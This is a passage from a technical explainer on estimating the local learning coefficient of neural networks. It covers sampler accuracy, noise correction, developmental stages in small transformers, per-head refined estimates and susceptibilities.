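Mini-batches cause a second problem, because the loss on a mini-batch differs randomly from the loss on the full dataset. These errors tend to cancel in the standard estimator, which averages the losses, but they increase a variance, and the formula then multiplies that increase by a². Cai demonstrated this on the loss x² with a = 10,000. Each measured loss had a random error of about 0.002. Even after Cai averaged 64 measurements at every sampled point, the remaining noise added 6.25 to an estimate that should have been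 about 0.5, and the raw result was 6.83.

Cai's correction, the Shift-Invariant Variance Estimator (SIVE), measures the noise and subtracts it. At each sampled point, it evaluates the loss on several independent mini-batches. The parameters are the same for all of them, so any difference between the losses is noise. In the toy example, SIVE gave 0.58. Cai proved that the correction removes this noise without bias for any set of sampled points, provided the mini-batches used for measuring are independent of those that drive the sampler.

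On the MNIST networks, the correction changed the shape of the curve. The table gives averages over the five networks.

| Epoch | Standard estimate | Raw variance estimate | SIVE | Share of raw variance due to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 3,084 | 1,385 | 55.1% |
| 40 | 253 | 801 | 180 | 77.5% |
| 100 | 373 | 559 | 228 | 59.2% |

In all five networks, SIVE reached its lowest point between epochs 37 and 49 and had risen by between 28% and 39% by epoch 100. The raw variance estimate fell over the same period in every network because the noise shrank faster than the corrected signal grew, so the raw curve doesn't show the turning point.

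The meaning of the turning point is much less clear. Cai repeated the measurement at four tether widths, and the late rise appeared in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and width. But after Cai subtracted the part of each loss change predicted by the slope at the checkpoint, the rise appeared in only 3 of the 20. This makes a purely geometric explanation doubtful, but it doesn't prove that the slope caused the rise, because the subtraction isn't an exact correction for slope. The share of noise at epoch 40 also varied from 62.5% to 88.2% with the tether width, so 77.5% can't be assumed to hold for other models. The method also takes a lot of compute. At every sampled point, Cai used 512 mini-batches of 64 images, which together are more than half the size of the training set.

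### Checks against known values

For most networks nobody knows the true LLC, so estimates can't be checked against it. The main exception is the *deep linear network*, which multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another with nothing in between. The two-weight network with output xy times its input is the smallest example. A deep linear network can compute only what a single matrix could, but its loss landscape is highly degenerate. In 2024, Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the lowest LLC among its perfect solutions.

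Lau and colleagues generated several hundred random deep linear networks, with about a thousand to about 100 million parameters, and compared their LLC estimates with the values from Aoyagi's formula. The estimates were close across the whole range. They were also close when the researchers first trained the networks and estimated the LLC at the solution training found, as one has to do in practice. However, the formula gives the lowest LLC of any perfect solution, and the solution they tested could have had a higher one.

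Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed that uncertainty by constructing solutions whose exact LLC they could calculate. They compared five samplers, using the most degenerate solutions for networks of up to about 100 million parameters. For less degenerate solutions, they had to stay below about 10,000 parameters because calculating the exact value becomes too slow.

They judged RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD the best variant. It gives each parameter its own step size, which is smaller where recent gradients have been large. A similar variant based on Adam, a common training method, performed almost as well. Both were accurate over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD, and their estimates varied less. Plain SGLD was also accurate on average at some step sizes, but a significant fraction of its runs diverged at those step sizes.

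For tracking a model through training, the order of the estimates matters more than their absolute size. Hitchcock and Hoogland counted how often the network with the higher true LLC in a pair also got the higher estimate. With the two best samplers, the estimates ranked networks well even at step sizes too small for accurate absolute values, so order seems easier to recover than size. But the paired networks differed in depth and width, so their LLCs could be far apart. Neighbouring checkpoints of one model may differ much less, which would make them harder to rank.

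The errors also depended on how degenerate the solution was. Plain SGLD was accurate at the less degenerate solutions and too low at the most degenerate ones. The two adaptive samplers were systematically too high at the less degenerate solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. Two other samplers that use momentum did best overall on these small networks. A bias that changes with degeneracy could exaggerate or hide a real change in the LLC over training, whereas a constant bias would matter little.

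Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues point out that SGLD isn't guaranteed to converge, and that convergence is hard to judge when the true value is unknown. Hitchcock and Hoogland explain why the existing proofs don't apply. Many of them assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows faster than linearly once there are two or more layers. Related results show that samplers of this kind can diverge on such losses. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider it an open problem why the estimates are nevertheless good.

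Deep linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy. At any perfect solution of such a network, the LLC is half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of perfect solutions. The loss x⁴ has one such direction, but its LLC is 1/4 rather than 1/2. Success on deep linear networks is therefore weak evidence that the estimator works at minima of that kind, which real networks may well have.

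Exact LLC values for nonlinear networks are starting to appear. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for networks much simpler than a transformer, with one hidden layer whose units square their input. Under certain conditions, a network with d inputs, K hidden units and p outputs has an LLC of K(d + p − 1)/2. With 10 inputs, 4 hidden units and 5 outputs, the LLC is 28, compared with 30 for a regular model with the same 60 parameters. It is lower because each hidden unit's weights can be rescaled in one way without changing the network's output.

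In language models, researchers can check only whether estimates are consistent. Lau and colleagues trained a two-layer, 3.4-million-parameter transformer ten times and found very similar estimates at the end of each run. Hitchcock and Hoogland tracked the estimate for one attention head of a four-layer transformer during training, varying only that head's weights. The RMSProp variant gave similar curves at different step sizes, but plain SGLD did not. When the steps were too large, the RMSProp variant returned no number, whereas plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong one.

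## How are training stages read from the curve?

Hoogland and colleagues estimate the LLC at many checkpoints, plot the estimates against training steps and look for where the curve levels off. They treat each plateau as a boundary and call the training between two neighbouring boundaries a *developmental stage*.

Reading stages from the LLC curve relies on an analogy with Bayesian learning, where sudden jumps occur between solutions. A flat stretch of the curve may mean that the network has settled on one solution, and a rise or fall may mean that it is moving to the next. Hoogland and colleagues expect these moves to be gradual in larger networks, with brief pauses between them.

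### From a curve to boundaries

The procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate the LLC at each checkpoint, with the same settings throughout.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the noisy estimates with a *Gaussian process*, a standard statistical method for this.
3. Compute the slope of the smooth curve with respect to the logarithm of the training step.
4. Mark a boundary wherever the slope is zero. Also mark one where the slope comes within a chosen tolerance of zero and is closer to zero than at the neighbouring checkpoints.

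The logarithm is there because the LLC, like the loss, changes more slowly as training goes on. On a logarithmic step axis, a rise of 5 between steps 1,000 and 2,000 is as steep as a rise of 5 between steps 10,000 and 20,000.

Suppose the smoothed curve has these values:

| Step | LLC estimate | Change since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | |
| 2,000 | 20 | +10 |
| 4,000 | 21 | +1 |
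| 8,000 | 31 | +10 |
| 16,000 | 28 | −3 |

The curve peaks near step 8,000, so its slope passes through zero there and the procedure marks a boundary at any tolerance. Between steps 2,000 and 4,000, the slope drops to about 1 per doubling of the step number but doesn't reach zero, so the procedure marks a boundary there only if the tolerance is at least that large. With a smaller tolerance, the rises before and after this interval count as a single stage.

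Hoogland and colleagues list four choices that affect the result: the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance, and whether to measure the slope against the logarithm of the step number. Once the curve is smoothed, using the logarithm can affect only the pauses. It multiplies the ordinary slope by the step number, so the slope is still zero at the same peaks and troughs. After an analyst makes these choices, the procedure finds the boundaries without further judgement.

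### Five stages in a small language model

In their main experiment, Hoogland and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers of attention heads and about three million parameters. Training ran for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They left out the layers that process each token separately, which a standard transformer also has, to match models that Olsson and colleagues had already studied. Those models were known to form induction heads, so the researchers had at least one definite change to look for.

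The procedure divided training into five stages.

| Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC estimate | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three or four tokens, and the use of position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Attention to the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction |
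| 17,000 to 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing identified |

Two of the four boundaries are turning points in the estimate, a peak at step 6,500 and a trough at step 8,500. The other two, at steps 900 and 17,000, are pauses between stages in which the estimate rose, so they depend on the tolerance.

Hoogland and colleagues tested whether the stages were meaningful by looking for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure, using scores that don't involve the LLC.

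For the first stage, they compared the model's predictions with how often each token follows the current one in the training data. The two matched most closely at about step 900, when the score for this comparison, measured in the same units as the loss, was only 0.3 above its lowest possible value. At that point the model was predicting almost entirely from the current token. For example, it had learned that "strugg" is often followed by "le".

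After step 900, the model began to use information about each token's position in the text. Removing this information now clearly increased the loss, whereas before it had made almost no difference. The model also became much better at completing common sequences such as "L", "in", "ux". This could have been a side effect of using context better in general, so the researchers compared the loss on the last token of 1,000 common sequences with the loss at the same position in ordinary text. The loss fell more on the common sequences.

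The next two stages built the *induction circuit*, in which heads in both layers work together. One of the test passages was the opening of a Harry Potter novel, where the name "Dursley" consists of the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". The circuit handles a repeated name as follows:

1. At each token, a *previous-token head* in the first layer records which token came just before. At "urs", it records "D".
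2. When "D" appears again, an induction head in the second layer looks for a token with "D" recorded as its predecessor, and finds "urs".
3. The induction head raises the probability that "urs" comes next.

Random sequences of tokens are useful for detecting these heads because nothing else in them helps predict the next token. In 10,000 such sequences, two first-layer heads increasingly attended to the previous token during the third and fourth stages. In another 10,000, each containing one repeated token, two second-layer heads began to attend to its first occurrence during the fourth stage. The loss on the 500th token of ordinary text also dropped relative to the loss on the 50th, as expected when a model makes better use of earlier tokens.

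The induction heads therefore appeared between steps 8,500 and 17,000, while the LLC estimate rose by 8.62. This dates their appearance only loosely, since the stage lasts 8,500 steps. By comparing the weights of the two layers, Hoogland and colleagues found that the future induction heads started to read from first-layer heads near step 900, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs showed any sign of induction. The boundary at step 8,500 matches the point at which the heads visibly began to perform induction, about 7,600 steps after the circuit started to form.

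In the third stage, the LLC estimate fell while the previous-token heads were developing. This stage is harder to explain, because a new mechanism should make more of the parameters matter and so raise the estimate. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the fall may be related to how the heads interact, but they leave the question to future work.

They found no significant change in the last stage, but their scores could have missed one. The estimates late in training were too noisy to tell whether the stage should be divided further.

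A one-layer version of the model gave mixed support. It best matched the two-token statistics at step 900, as the larger model did, and began to use position and common sequences at the same time. But step 900 was its second boundary rather than its first, because the LLC estimate had already turned downward at around step 400. The researchers did not closely investigate why.

Hoogland and colleagues searched for changes that matched the stage boundaries, in a kind of model whose main mechanisms were already known. This is a reasonable way to explore, but it gives weaker evidence for the stages than predicting a change from the LLC curve and then testing for it. It also provides little information about how often the estimate moves when no mechanism has changed.

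### A regression model with a falling LLC

The second experiment trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters on *in-context linear regression*, a task in which the model has to fit a linear formula to the examples in its input. Each training sequence is like a pile of receipts from one shop. Every receipt lists how much of each item a customer bought and the total paid, which includes a small random error. The prices are unknown and differ from shop to shop. The model has to predict each total, so it does better if it can work out the prices from the earlier receipts. In the actual data, the quantities and prices are random numbers that average zero.

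| Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC estimate | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | The model learned to predict about zero every time |
| 1,000 to 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | It learned to use the earlier examples |
| 40,000 to 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | It got worse on unusually large inputs |
| 126,000 to 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The same decline continued |
| 320,000 to 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing identified |

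Predicting zero is the best strategy for a model that ignores the other receipts, so the first stage resembles the language model's first stage. Both models learned the best prediction from the current input alone before they learned to use context.

During the third and fourth stages, the model kept improving slightly on typical sequences but became less reliable on rare ones. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that part of the fall in the LLC came from the model's normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network and multiply each one by a trainable weight. A large fraction of the weights in the last normalization layer went to zero during these stages, and in the fourth stage weights in earlier normalization layers did too.

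When a normalization weight is zero, the later weights that act only on the signal it multiplies have no effect, and each of them can lower the LLC by up to 1/2. Hoogland and colleagues work out a similar case with two weight matrices in a row. If the first matrix loses one independent direction of output and the second has 50 outputs, 50 numbers in the second matrix stop mattering and the LLC drops by 25. A modest collapse could therefore account for falls as large as those in the table.

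The paper gives several reasons for caution. The argument requires the weights to be exactly zero, but in some layers they only became small. Other changes could have contributed to the fall. The argument also relies on the analogy between Bayesian learning and ordinary training.

### Comparison with other measures and seeds

The loss curve of the regression model clearly shows the stage boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000, and the LLC reveals two later ones, at 126,000 and 320,000. In the language model, the boundaries are harder to see in the loss, so the LLC adds more information.

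Hoogland and colleagues also tracked the trace and the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian in the regression model. These statistics, which mostly reflect the few steepest directions, showed only one of the four boundaries. Curvature and the LLC sometimes moved in opposite directions. Both rose early in the second stage, but from about step 20,000 the curvature fell while the LLC estimate continued to rise. Both fell from the start of the third stage until about step 120,000, when the curvature began to rise again.

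To see whether the stages were specific to one run, the researchers trained each model five times with different starting parameters and data order. The first four stages appeared in all five runs of the language model. The last stage was less stable, and the procedure split it in two in three runs. All five runs of the regression model had the same five stages, with very little variation.

The curves are consistent across these repetitions, but the detailed interpretation of each stage comes from one main run of each model. Hoogland and colleagues say that the interpretation applies specifically to those runs.

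Random error in the estimates matters most for the smallest changes. In the regression model, estimates repeated with different random draws had a standard deviation of about 4.2, averaged over training, which is larger than the rise of 3.56 in the last stage. The rise may still be real, because smoothing over many checkpoints reduces the error and the stage recurred in every run, but comparing a single pair of checkpoints could not have established it.

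### When one solution replaces another

In most of these stages, the model added an ability to those it already had. Reorganization during fine-tuning may look more like replacing one way of doing a task with another. Two studies tracked the LLC through changes of this kind.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, used the same receipts task with a larger model (2.65 million parameters). They limited the number of shops in the training data, which made two solutions possible. The general solution calculates the prices from the receipts alone, so it also works for new shops. The memorizing solution stores every training shop's prices and identifies the shop the receipts probably came from. It is more accurate than the general solution on those shops and less accurate on all others.

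With 16 to 128 shops, the models first approached the general solution and then shifted to the memorizing one. The loss on new shops fell before this shift and rose after it, with the turning point at about step 2,600 for 16 shops and step 14,700 for 128. The turning point dates the shift without relying on the LLC, but it reflects the models' behaviour rather than their internal components.

The free energy formula explains the handover if memorizing has a lower loss but a higher LLC. To test this, Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC of fully trained models. The estimate for memorizing models grew with the number of shops and overtook the estimate for the general solution at around the number where the handovers began, as the explanation requires.

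Two results fit less well. The LLC estimate of the memorizing models stopped growing above 32 shops, although there were more prices to store, which suggests that the models memorized incompletely. With 362 or more shops, the models kept the general solution until training ended at step 150,000, but in the Bayesian account, models should eventually memorize however many shops there are. Carroll and colleagues consider several reasons for this difference, such as limited capacity or too little training, but can't decide between them.

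For a detector, the curves during training matter more than the comparison of finished models, and these curves gave mixed results. In some runs with fewer shops, the LLC estimate spiked at about the time the model changed from one solution to the other. In runs with more shops, the spike was weaker or absent. The estimate was still higher than in a model that never memorized, but the curve did not clearly show when the change happened.

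Carroll and colleagues think a fall in the LLC estimate late in training may have hidden it. The fall occurred in every run, possibly because of the same collapse of weights that Hoogland and colleagues had seen. With more shops, the handover came later, close to this fall or during it, so a rise from memorization and a fall from collapsing weights could have partly cancelled out. A single LLC estimate for the whole model combines the effects of all the changes happening at once, which is one reason to make separate estimates for single heads.

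In the second study, one solution replaced another while the LLC fell. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads to sort lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. The trained model writes out the sorted list one number at a time. At each step, it attends most to the smallest number in the list larger than the one it just wrote, and copies it.

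The LLC estimate rose quickly while the model learned to sort, then levelled off. During this flat stretch both heads copied numbers, and the ranges they covered overlapped. The heads then divided the numbers between them, each handling its own ranges. The loss improved and the LLC estimate fell moderately. The same division appeared when the researchers removed *weight decay*, a common training setting that pushes weights towards zero, so weight decay cannot be the only cause.

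The division of labour between heads may not be the only reason the LLC falls. Urdshals and Urdshals saw a slight fall even in a model with one head.

The heads changed roles again when the researchers trained the model on lists whose numbers were closer together, with an average gap of 2.2 instead of 4.7. The heads divided the numbers as before, but one head's share kept shrinking and the LLC estimate kept falling. When the estimate reached its minimum, that head began to lower the scores of the numbers it attended to, while the other head copied the whole range. The researchers call this *copy-suppression*, after a similar mechanism in GPT-2. In this case, the minimum in the LLC curve coincided with a clear reorganization, even though the new mechanism contributed little to performance. Ablating the suppressing head left the accuracy unchanged and raised the loss only slightly.

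Urdshals and Urdshals chose their stage boundaries by eye, using the LLC, the loss and the heads themselves, instead of the automatic procedure. They note that they would have missed the stage in which the heads overlapped if they had relied only on peaks and troughs. That stage was a long plateau during which the model sorted in a distinct, stable way. A method that treats plateaus as boundaries between stages can miss a stage like this.

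Across these handovers, the LLC estimate spiked, showed no clear sign of the handover, fell, or reached a minimum. A detector that flagged only rises would have missed some of the handovers, and the direction of a change isn't enough to identify what kind of change it was.

### Cause, universality and small changes

Hoogland and colleagues describe their evidence for a link between degeneracy and development as suggestive, and leave it to future work to show that one causes the other. An earlier version of their paper was titled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, but the latest version replaces "Drives" with "and". The local learning coefficient can work as a detector without a causal link if changes in degeneracy and development reliably coincide, but a handful of small models cannot show that they do.

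The researchers call the two experiments case studies and expect that other architectures, data or training settings could make a model develop differently. The sequence of stages in the language model is therefore not a template for reading another model's curve.

Hoogland and colleagues also don't claim that the curve shows every change, and the procedure did not separate some smaller changes in the regression model. At about step 23,000, in the middle of the second stage, the model stopped getting better at using the later examples in a sequence but kept improving on the early ones. Its performance on extreme inputs also got worse, recovered and got worse again within the second and third stages. The researchers suggest that these changes could be substages, but the LLC curve has no boundaries there.

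Every curve described here comes from a model that started from random parameters, so the large early rises reflect mechanisms forming for the first time. The closest thing to fine-tuning is a follow-up test in which Urdshals and Urdshals took the finished sorting model whose heads had divided the numbers and trained it further on lists with small gaps. It switched to copy-suppression. When they trained a copy-suppressing model further on the original lists, it did not switch back. They suspect this is partly because the copy-suppressing solution has a much lower LLC, which may make it harder for training to leave.

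## What do versions for single heads and chosen data add?

Refined LLCs separate changes that a whole-model estimate combines. A *weight-refined LLC* lets only one component's weights vary, and a *data-refined LLC* measures the loss on a dataset the researcher chooses. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) introduced both and used them to follow individual attention heads through training.

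### Restricting the weights and the data

The refined LLC applies the same volume law to the weights of one head and the loss on chosen data. Let v be the head's weights and u all the other weights, with values v* and u* at the checkpoint. With u fixed at u*, V(ε) is now the volume of the values of v near v* whose loss on the chosen data is within ε of the checkpoint's loss. The refined LLC is the rate at which this volume shrinks as ε goes to zero.

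Suppose the loss is x² + y⁴, where x is a weight in one head and y is a weight in another. The weight-refined LLC is 1/2 for the first head and 1/4 for the second. On data where the second head has no effect, the loss is just x², and that head's LLC is 0.

The sampler changes in the same two ways. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) gives the SGLD update for a single component, which is the usual update applied only to v. The other weights stay fixed but are still used to compute the loss. Wang and colleagues implement this by projecting each update onto the head's weights, which sets the update to zero for every other weight. The gradients and the losses averaged in the estimate are both computed on mini-batches from the chosen dataset. Each head needs its own sampling run, so a model with 16 heads needs 16 runs per checkpoint and dataset.

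Wang and colleagues used four chains of 200 steps, with nβ at 30 and γ at 200. By the formula for a quadratic loss, a direction with curvature γ/nβ, or about 6.7, contributes half its full value, and flatter directions contribute less. The largest curvature they measured in the model was around 5,000. Their estimates therefore mainly reflect the steeper directions.

Choosing new data also makes the checkpoint less likely to be at a minimum of the loss. For example, a model trained on general text is unlikely to be at a minimum of the loss on code alone.

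### Heads of the same type have similar curves

Wang and colleagues studied the two-layer language model from Hoogland and colleagues' main experiment, using the same training run. The model has eight heads in each layer. To classify the heads without the LLC, they replaced each head's output with its average and collected the 1,000 predictions that worsened most. They then sorted these by pattern, partly automatically and partly by hand.

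Of the sixteen heads, two were previous-token heads, two were induction heads and one attended almost entirely to the current token. The other eleven were *multigram heads*, which memorize common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps, such as "prevent ... from".

The heads' LLC curves were similar early in training and then diverged by type. In the second layer, four clustering methods consistently separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. A random pair from the eight heads would be the induction heads one time in 28, so the match is unlikely to be chance. The types separated less clearly in the first layer, where one multigram head joined the previous-token and current-token heads when the methods had to form only two groups. Wang and colleagues chose the number of groups by eye, because the standard measures of cluster quality weren't useful with only eight curves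 per layer.

In the second layer, heads that follow a simple rule ended with lower LLC estimates than multigram heads, which memorize many phrases. This fits the reading of the LLC as a measure of complexity, since an induction head can copy any repeated sequence with one rule, while a multigram head has to store information about each phrase. Among the multigram heads, the final estimate correlated with the number of distinct phrases that ablations had linked to the head.

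Other measures give some of the same information. Wang and colleagues also tried *resampling ablation*, which replaces a head's output with its output on a different text. It ranked the heads at the end of training in nearly the same order as the LLC estimates did, and it took less computation. During training, though, both ablation and the Hessian trace distinguished one of the induction heads less clearly than the LLC did. Ablation was better at distinguishing a first-layer head that attended to spaces for part of training before becoming an ordinary multigram head.

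Three more training runs gave broadly similar curves. Two of the four runs had two induction heads and two previous-token heads, and the other two had one of each. Clusters fitted to the first run mostly sorted the heads of the other runs correctly, but made a few errors in the first layer, such as grouping a previous-token head with the current-token head.

Some of these runs lacked the third stage, in which the whole model's LLC estimate fell, although Hoogland and colleagues had found it in all five of theirs. The estimates for the multigram heads still always began to fall after the second stage, so the curves for single heads showed a drop that was sometimes absent from the whole-model curve.

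### Code separates two induction heads

At the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly identical LLC estimates on the general training data. Wang and colleagues then measured every head on computer code. They expected the induction heads to score higher there, because code repeats variable names and syntax, and they expected multigram heads that had memorized ordinary phrases to score lower. Both predictions held. The two induction heads also differed on code, where head 6 scored clearly higher than head 7.

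This suggested that head 6 had specialized in the kinds of repetition common in code. Ablation supported the idea. The predictions that worsened most without head 6 tended to involve punctuation and special characters, which were less common among the predictions that depended on head 7.

The code curves also showed that the heads developed at different times, with head 6's curve peaking several thousand steps after head 7's. Wang and colleagues checked this timing with the in-context learning score, which Hoogland and colleagues had also used to compare losses on the 500th and 50th tokens. With head 7 ablated, any remaining fall in the score depends more on head 6, and this fall coincided with the peak in head 6's code curve. With head 6 ablated instead, the fall coincided with the peak in head 7's code curve. When they let the weights of both heads vary together, the peak coincided with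 the end of the fall in the intact model's score.

This is the most direct evidence so far that an LLC curve can show when a particular component changes. The whole-model curve had shown only that induction heads appeared somewhere within a stage of 8,500 steps. But the evidence comes from two heads in one training run, and the check used ablation to find when a behaviour appeared, without tracing how the circuit formed.

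For the whole model, changing the data often added little. The curves for children's stories, encyclopedia articles, scientific abstracts and several human languages looked like vertically shifted copies of the original, but the curve for code did not.

On several datasets, the curve's fall in the third stage also came earlier, from about step 5,500 to 8,000 instead of 6,500 to 8,500. Wang and colleagues think that raising nβ from 23 to 30 is a more likely cause than the change of data. If they are right, a modest change in the sampler's settings can move a stage boundary by as much as 1,000 steps.

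### A simpler model as the source of data

The data for a refined LLC can also come from another model. Wang and colleagues used such data to look for coordination between the layers of a two-layer transformer. A one-layer transformer can learn only fairly simple multigrams, and the two-layer model behaved much like one until around the third stage. Wang and colleagues suspected that more complex multigrams then began to displace the simple ones.

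To test this, they trained a one-layer transformer and used its predictions as the target. The loss measured the distance between the two models' predictions, so the two-layer model's refined LLC reflected the information each head held about simple multigrams. Early in training, these curves resembled the ones for ordinary text. Around the third stage, they began to drop relative to the ordinary-text curves, which suggested that the heads were losing information about simple multigrams.

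For some heads this was no surprise. The previous-token heads, for example, had started out predicting simple multigrams and later took on other roles. But the drop was also large for the multigram heads in the first layer, although ablation indicated that they were mainly involved in predicting multigrams throughout training. Wang and colleagues proposed that these heads had begun to supply information to the multigram heads in the second layer, and they checked this in several ways:

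- They compared the predictions that depended on each head at step 8,500 and at step 50,000. Early on, a first-layer head predicted the "ago" in "years ago". By the end, a second-layer head did this, and the first-layer head predicted "ago" only inside words such as "Santiago".
- They removed the first-layer multigram heads' contribution to a second-layer head that closes brackets, leaving their other effects intact. On nested brackets, this began to raise the loss at about the predicted time. Without nesting, the effect was small by the end of training.
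- They measured from the weights how strongly the second-layer heads read what each first-layer head writes. These scores rose together for the multigram heads during the fourth stage.

The handover of "ago" is a small reorganization, since a different component now does the computation. The refined curves led the researchers to a change that ablation had not made obvious, and separate tests then supported the finding. This is stronger evidence than an explanation found after a boundary was observed. However, the search was guided by an existing suspicion that simple multigrams would be displaced, which is why the researchers chose the one-layer model as the data source.

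### Locating a change as well as dating it

A whole-model curve can at best show when something changed, while refined curves can also show where and on what kind of data. In the house-sales model, a researcher could estimate each head's LLC on sales notes and on general text. If the curve for one early head rose near step 600 on the notes but stayed flat on general text, the researcher would know which head to ablate, on which examples and at which checkpoints.

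This removes some of the guesswork from ablation, but the researcher still has to guess which data will reveal the change. General text may contain too few house sales for the change to show, and a researcher who doesn't suspect that roles matter might not collect notes in both orders.

There are also many more curves to read. 144 heads and five datasets give 720, and some will probably peak near any given step by chance. A turning point in one curve is a reason to run an ablation, but it shouldn't count as a detection without that ablation.

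### When the values for single parts mislead

The LLC of a group of components is not generally the sum of their separate values. Ji and colleagues give the example of the loss (u + v)², where u and v belong to different components. With v fixed at zero, the loss is u², so the first component's LLC is 1/2, and by symmetry so is the second's. The LLC of the pair is also 1/2, rather than 1, because the loss depends only on u + v.

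For u² + v², each part again has an LLC of 1/2, but the pair has an LLC of 1. So we can't tell from the separate values whether two components share a job or do different jobs. Ji and colleagues prove that, for a quadratic loss, the joint estimate is at most the sum of the separate ones, and they found that it was below the sum for a group of heads in Pythia-1B.

Backup mechanisms cause a more serious problem. Suppose two components have strengths a and b, the model's output is a + b − ab, and the correct output is 1. If both strengths are 1, each component fully backs up the other, so setting either strength to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0.

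With u = a − 1 and v = b − 1, the output is 1 − uv, so the squared error is u²v². If only one component varies, the error stays at zero, so each weight-refined LLC is 0, but the LLC of the pair is 1/2. The separate values don't reveal the mechanism, for the same reason that single ablations don't.

Suppose such a backup forms during fine-tuning, with a staying at 1 while b grows from 0 to 1. The output is correct throughout. When only a varies, the squared error is (1 − b)²(a − 1)². The table gives the exact value for the original component and the estimate an ideal sampler would return with nβ at 100 and γ at 1.

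| Strength of backup b | LLC of original component | Estimate for original component | Estimate for backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1/2 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 1/2 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The backup changed but its curve stays flat, while the original component's curve falls even though its strength stayed the same. Most of that fall comes late, when the backup is nearly complete. The LLC of the pair is 1/2 at both the start and the end. A researcher who read these curves literally would pick the wrong component and date the change too late.

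Estimating components jointly can reveal this kind of redundancy, but a model with 144 heads has 10,296 pairs, and a backup can involve more than two heads. It is more practical to start with a group that researchers already have some reason to suspect of redundancy, as Wang and colleagues did with the two induction heads.

Fixing the other weights can also make a component look more degenerate than the model it belongs to. Ji and colleagues use the loss (y + x²)². If we define s as y + x², the loss is s², with an LLC of 1/2. They call this model regular in a looser sense than Watanabe's, meaning that the data constrain the same number of directions at every nearby point. But with y fixed at zero, the loss is x⁴, so the component containing x has an LLC of 1/4. That value depends on how the weights are divided. If we described the same model by x and s instead and held s at zero, changing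 x would not affect the loss, and the component's LLC would be 0.

Unlike the LLC of a whole model, a weight-refined LLC can change if new coordinates mix the component's weights with the model's other weights. Attention heads are a natural way to divide a transformer, but its computations may not follow that division.

### Susceptibilities

A data-refined LLC replaces one dataset with another, whereas a *susceptibility* measures how a component responds to a slight shift in the data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed this measure for language models in *Structural Inference*, and researchers have since applied it to a reward model, which scores another model's answers.

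Suppose a small fraction h of the training data comes from a new source, such as legal text. The sampler would then favour slightly different weights, and the average rise in loss from varying one component would change. The susceptibility is the rate of this change at h = 0, divided by nβ. Nobody has to retrain or resample the model on the new mixture, because the rate can be calculated from samples on the original data:

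χ = −covariance of φ and ΔL

Here φ is the rise in loss when only the component's weights vary, and ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original data. Multiplying the average of φ by nβ gives the weight-refined LLC estimate, so Baker and colleagues describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the LLC.

The new data can be as small as one token in its context. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) describes this per-token susceptibility as the component's response to giving that token sequence more weight in the data. Suppose three sampled settings of a head's weights raise the average loss by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. On the token "sat" after "The cat", the loss exceeds the average loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The two sets of numbers rise together, so their covariance is positive, and the susceptibility is the negative of that covariance, about −0.0007. Damage to the head tends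 to make "sat" less likely, which suggests the head supports this prediction. A positive susceptibility would suggest the head suppresses it.

The size of a raw susceptibility is hard to compare between components because, as Elliott and Murfet explain, the usual estimate contains an unknown factor that differs for each one. Researchers remove this factor by rescaling each component's values, which leaves only the pattern across tokens.

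Baker and colleagues calculated these patterns for the heads of the same kind of two-layer transformer, using 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets. They looked for groups of heads whose susceptibilities varied together. The strongest pattern was nearly the same in every head and mostly concerned where words begin and end. In all four training runs they examined, the second pattern separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others. They did not have to specify the circuit in advance, but they already knew which heads belonged to it, so they could check the result. This second pattern was small, accounting for 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second layer.

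*Patterning* (2026) tested the connection by giving training examples more or less weight according to the second pattern. This made the induction circuit form earlier or later. The pattern separates repeated sequences from word endings, so one would expect part of the effect from showing the model more or less repetition. Still, the result shows that a pattern found in a trained model can be used to identify data that influence when a circuit forms.

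## Does a change in the estimate mean that a mechanism has changed?

An LLC estimate can change when no mechanism has changed (a false alarm) or stay the same when one has (a miss). To count these errors, researchers need a model whose mechanism they already know throughout training, and only very small models come close to that.

### Arrows and polygons

The best evidence for the LLC comes from Chen and colleagues' network, which represents its six inputs as arrows. The LLC estimate rose at each sudden drop in the loss. Between drops, the arrows kept a known arrangement and the estimate stayed level.

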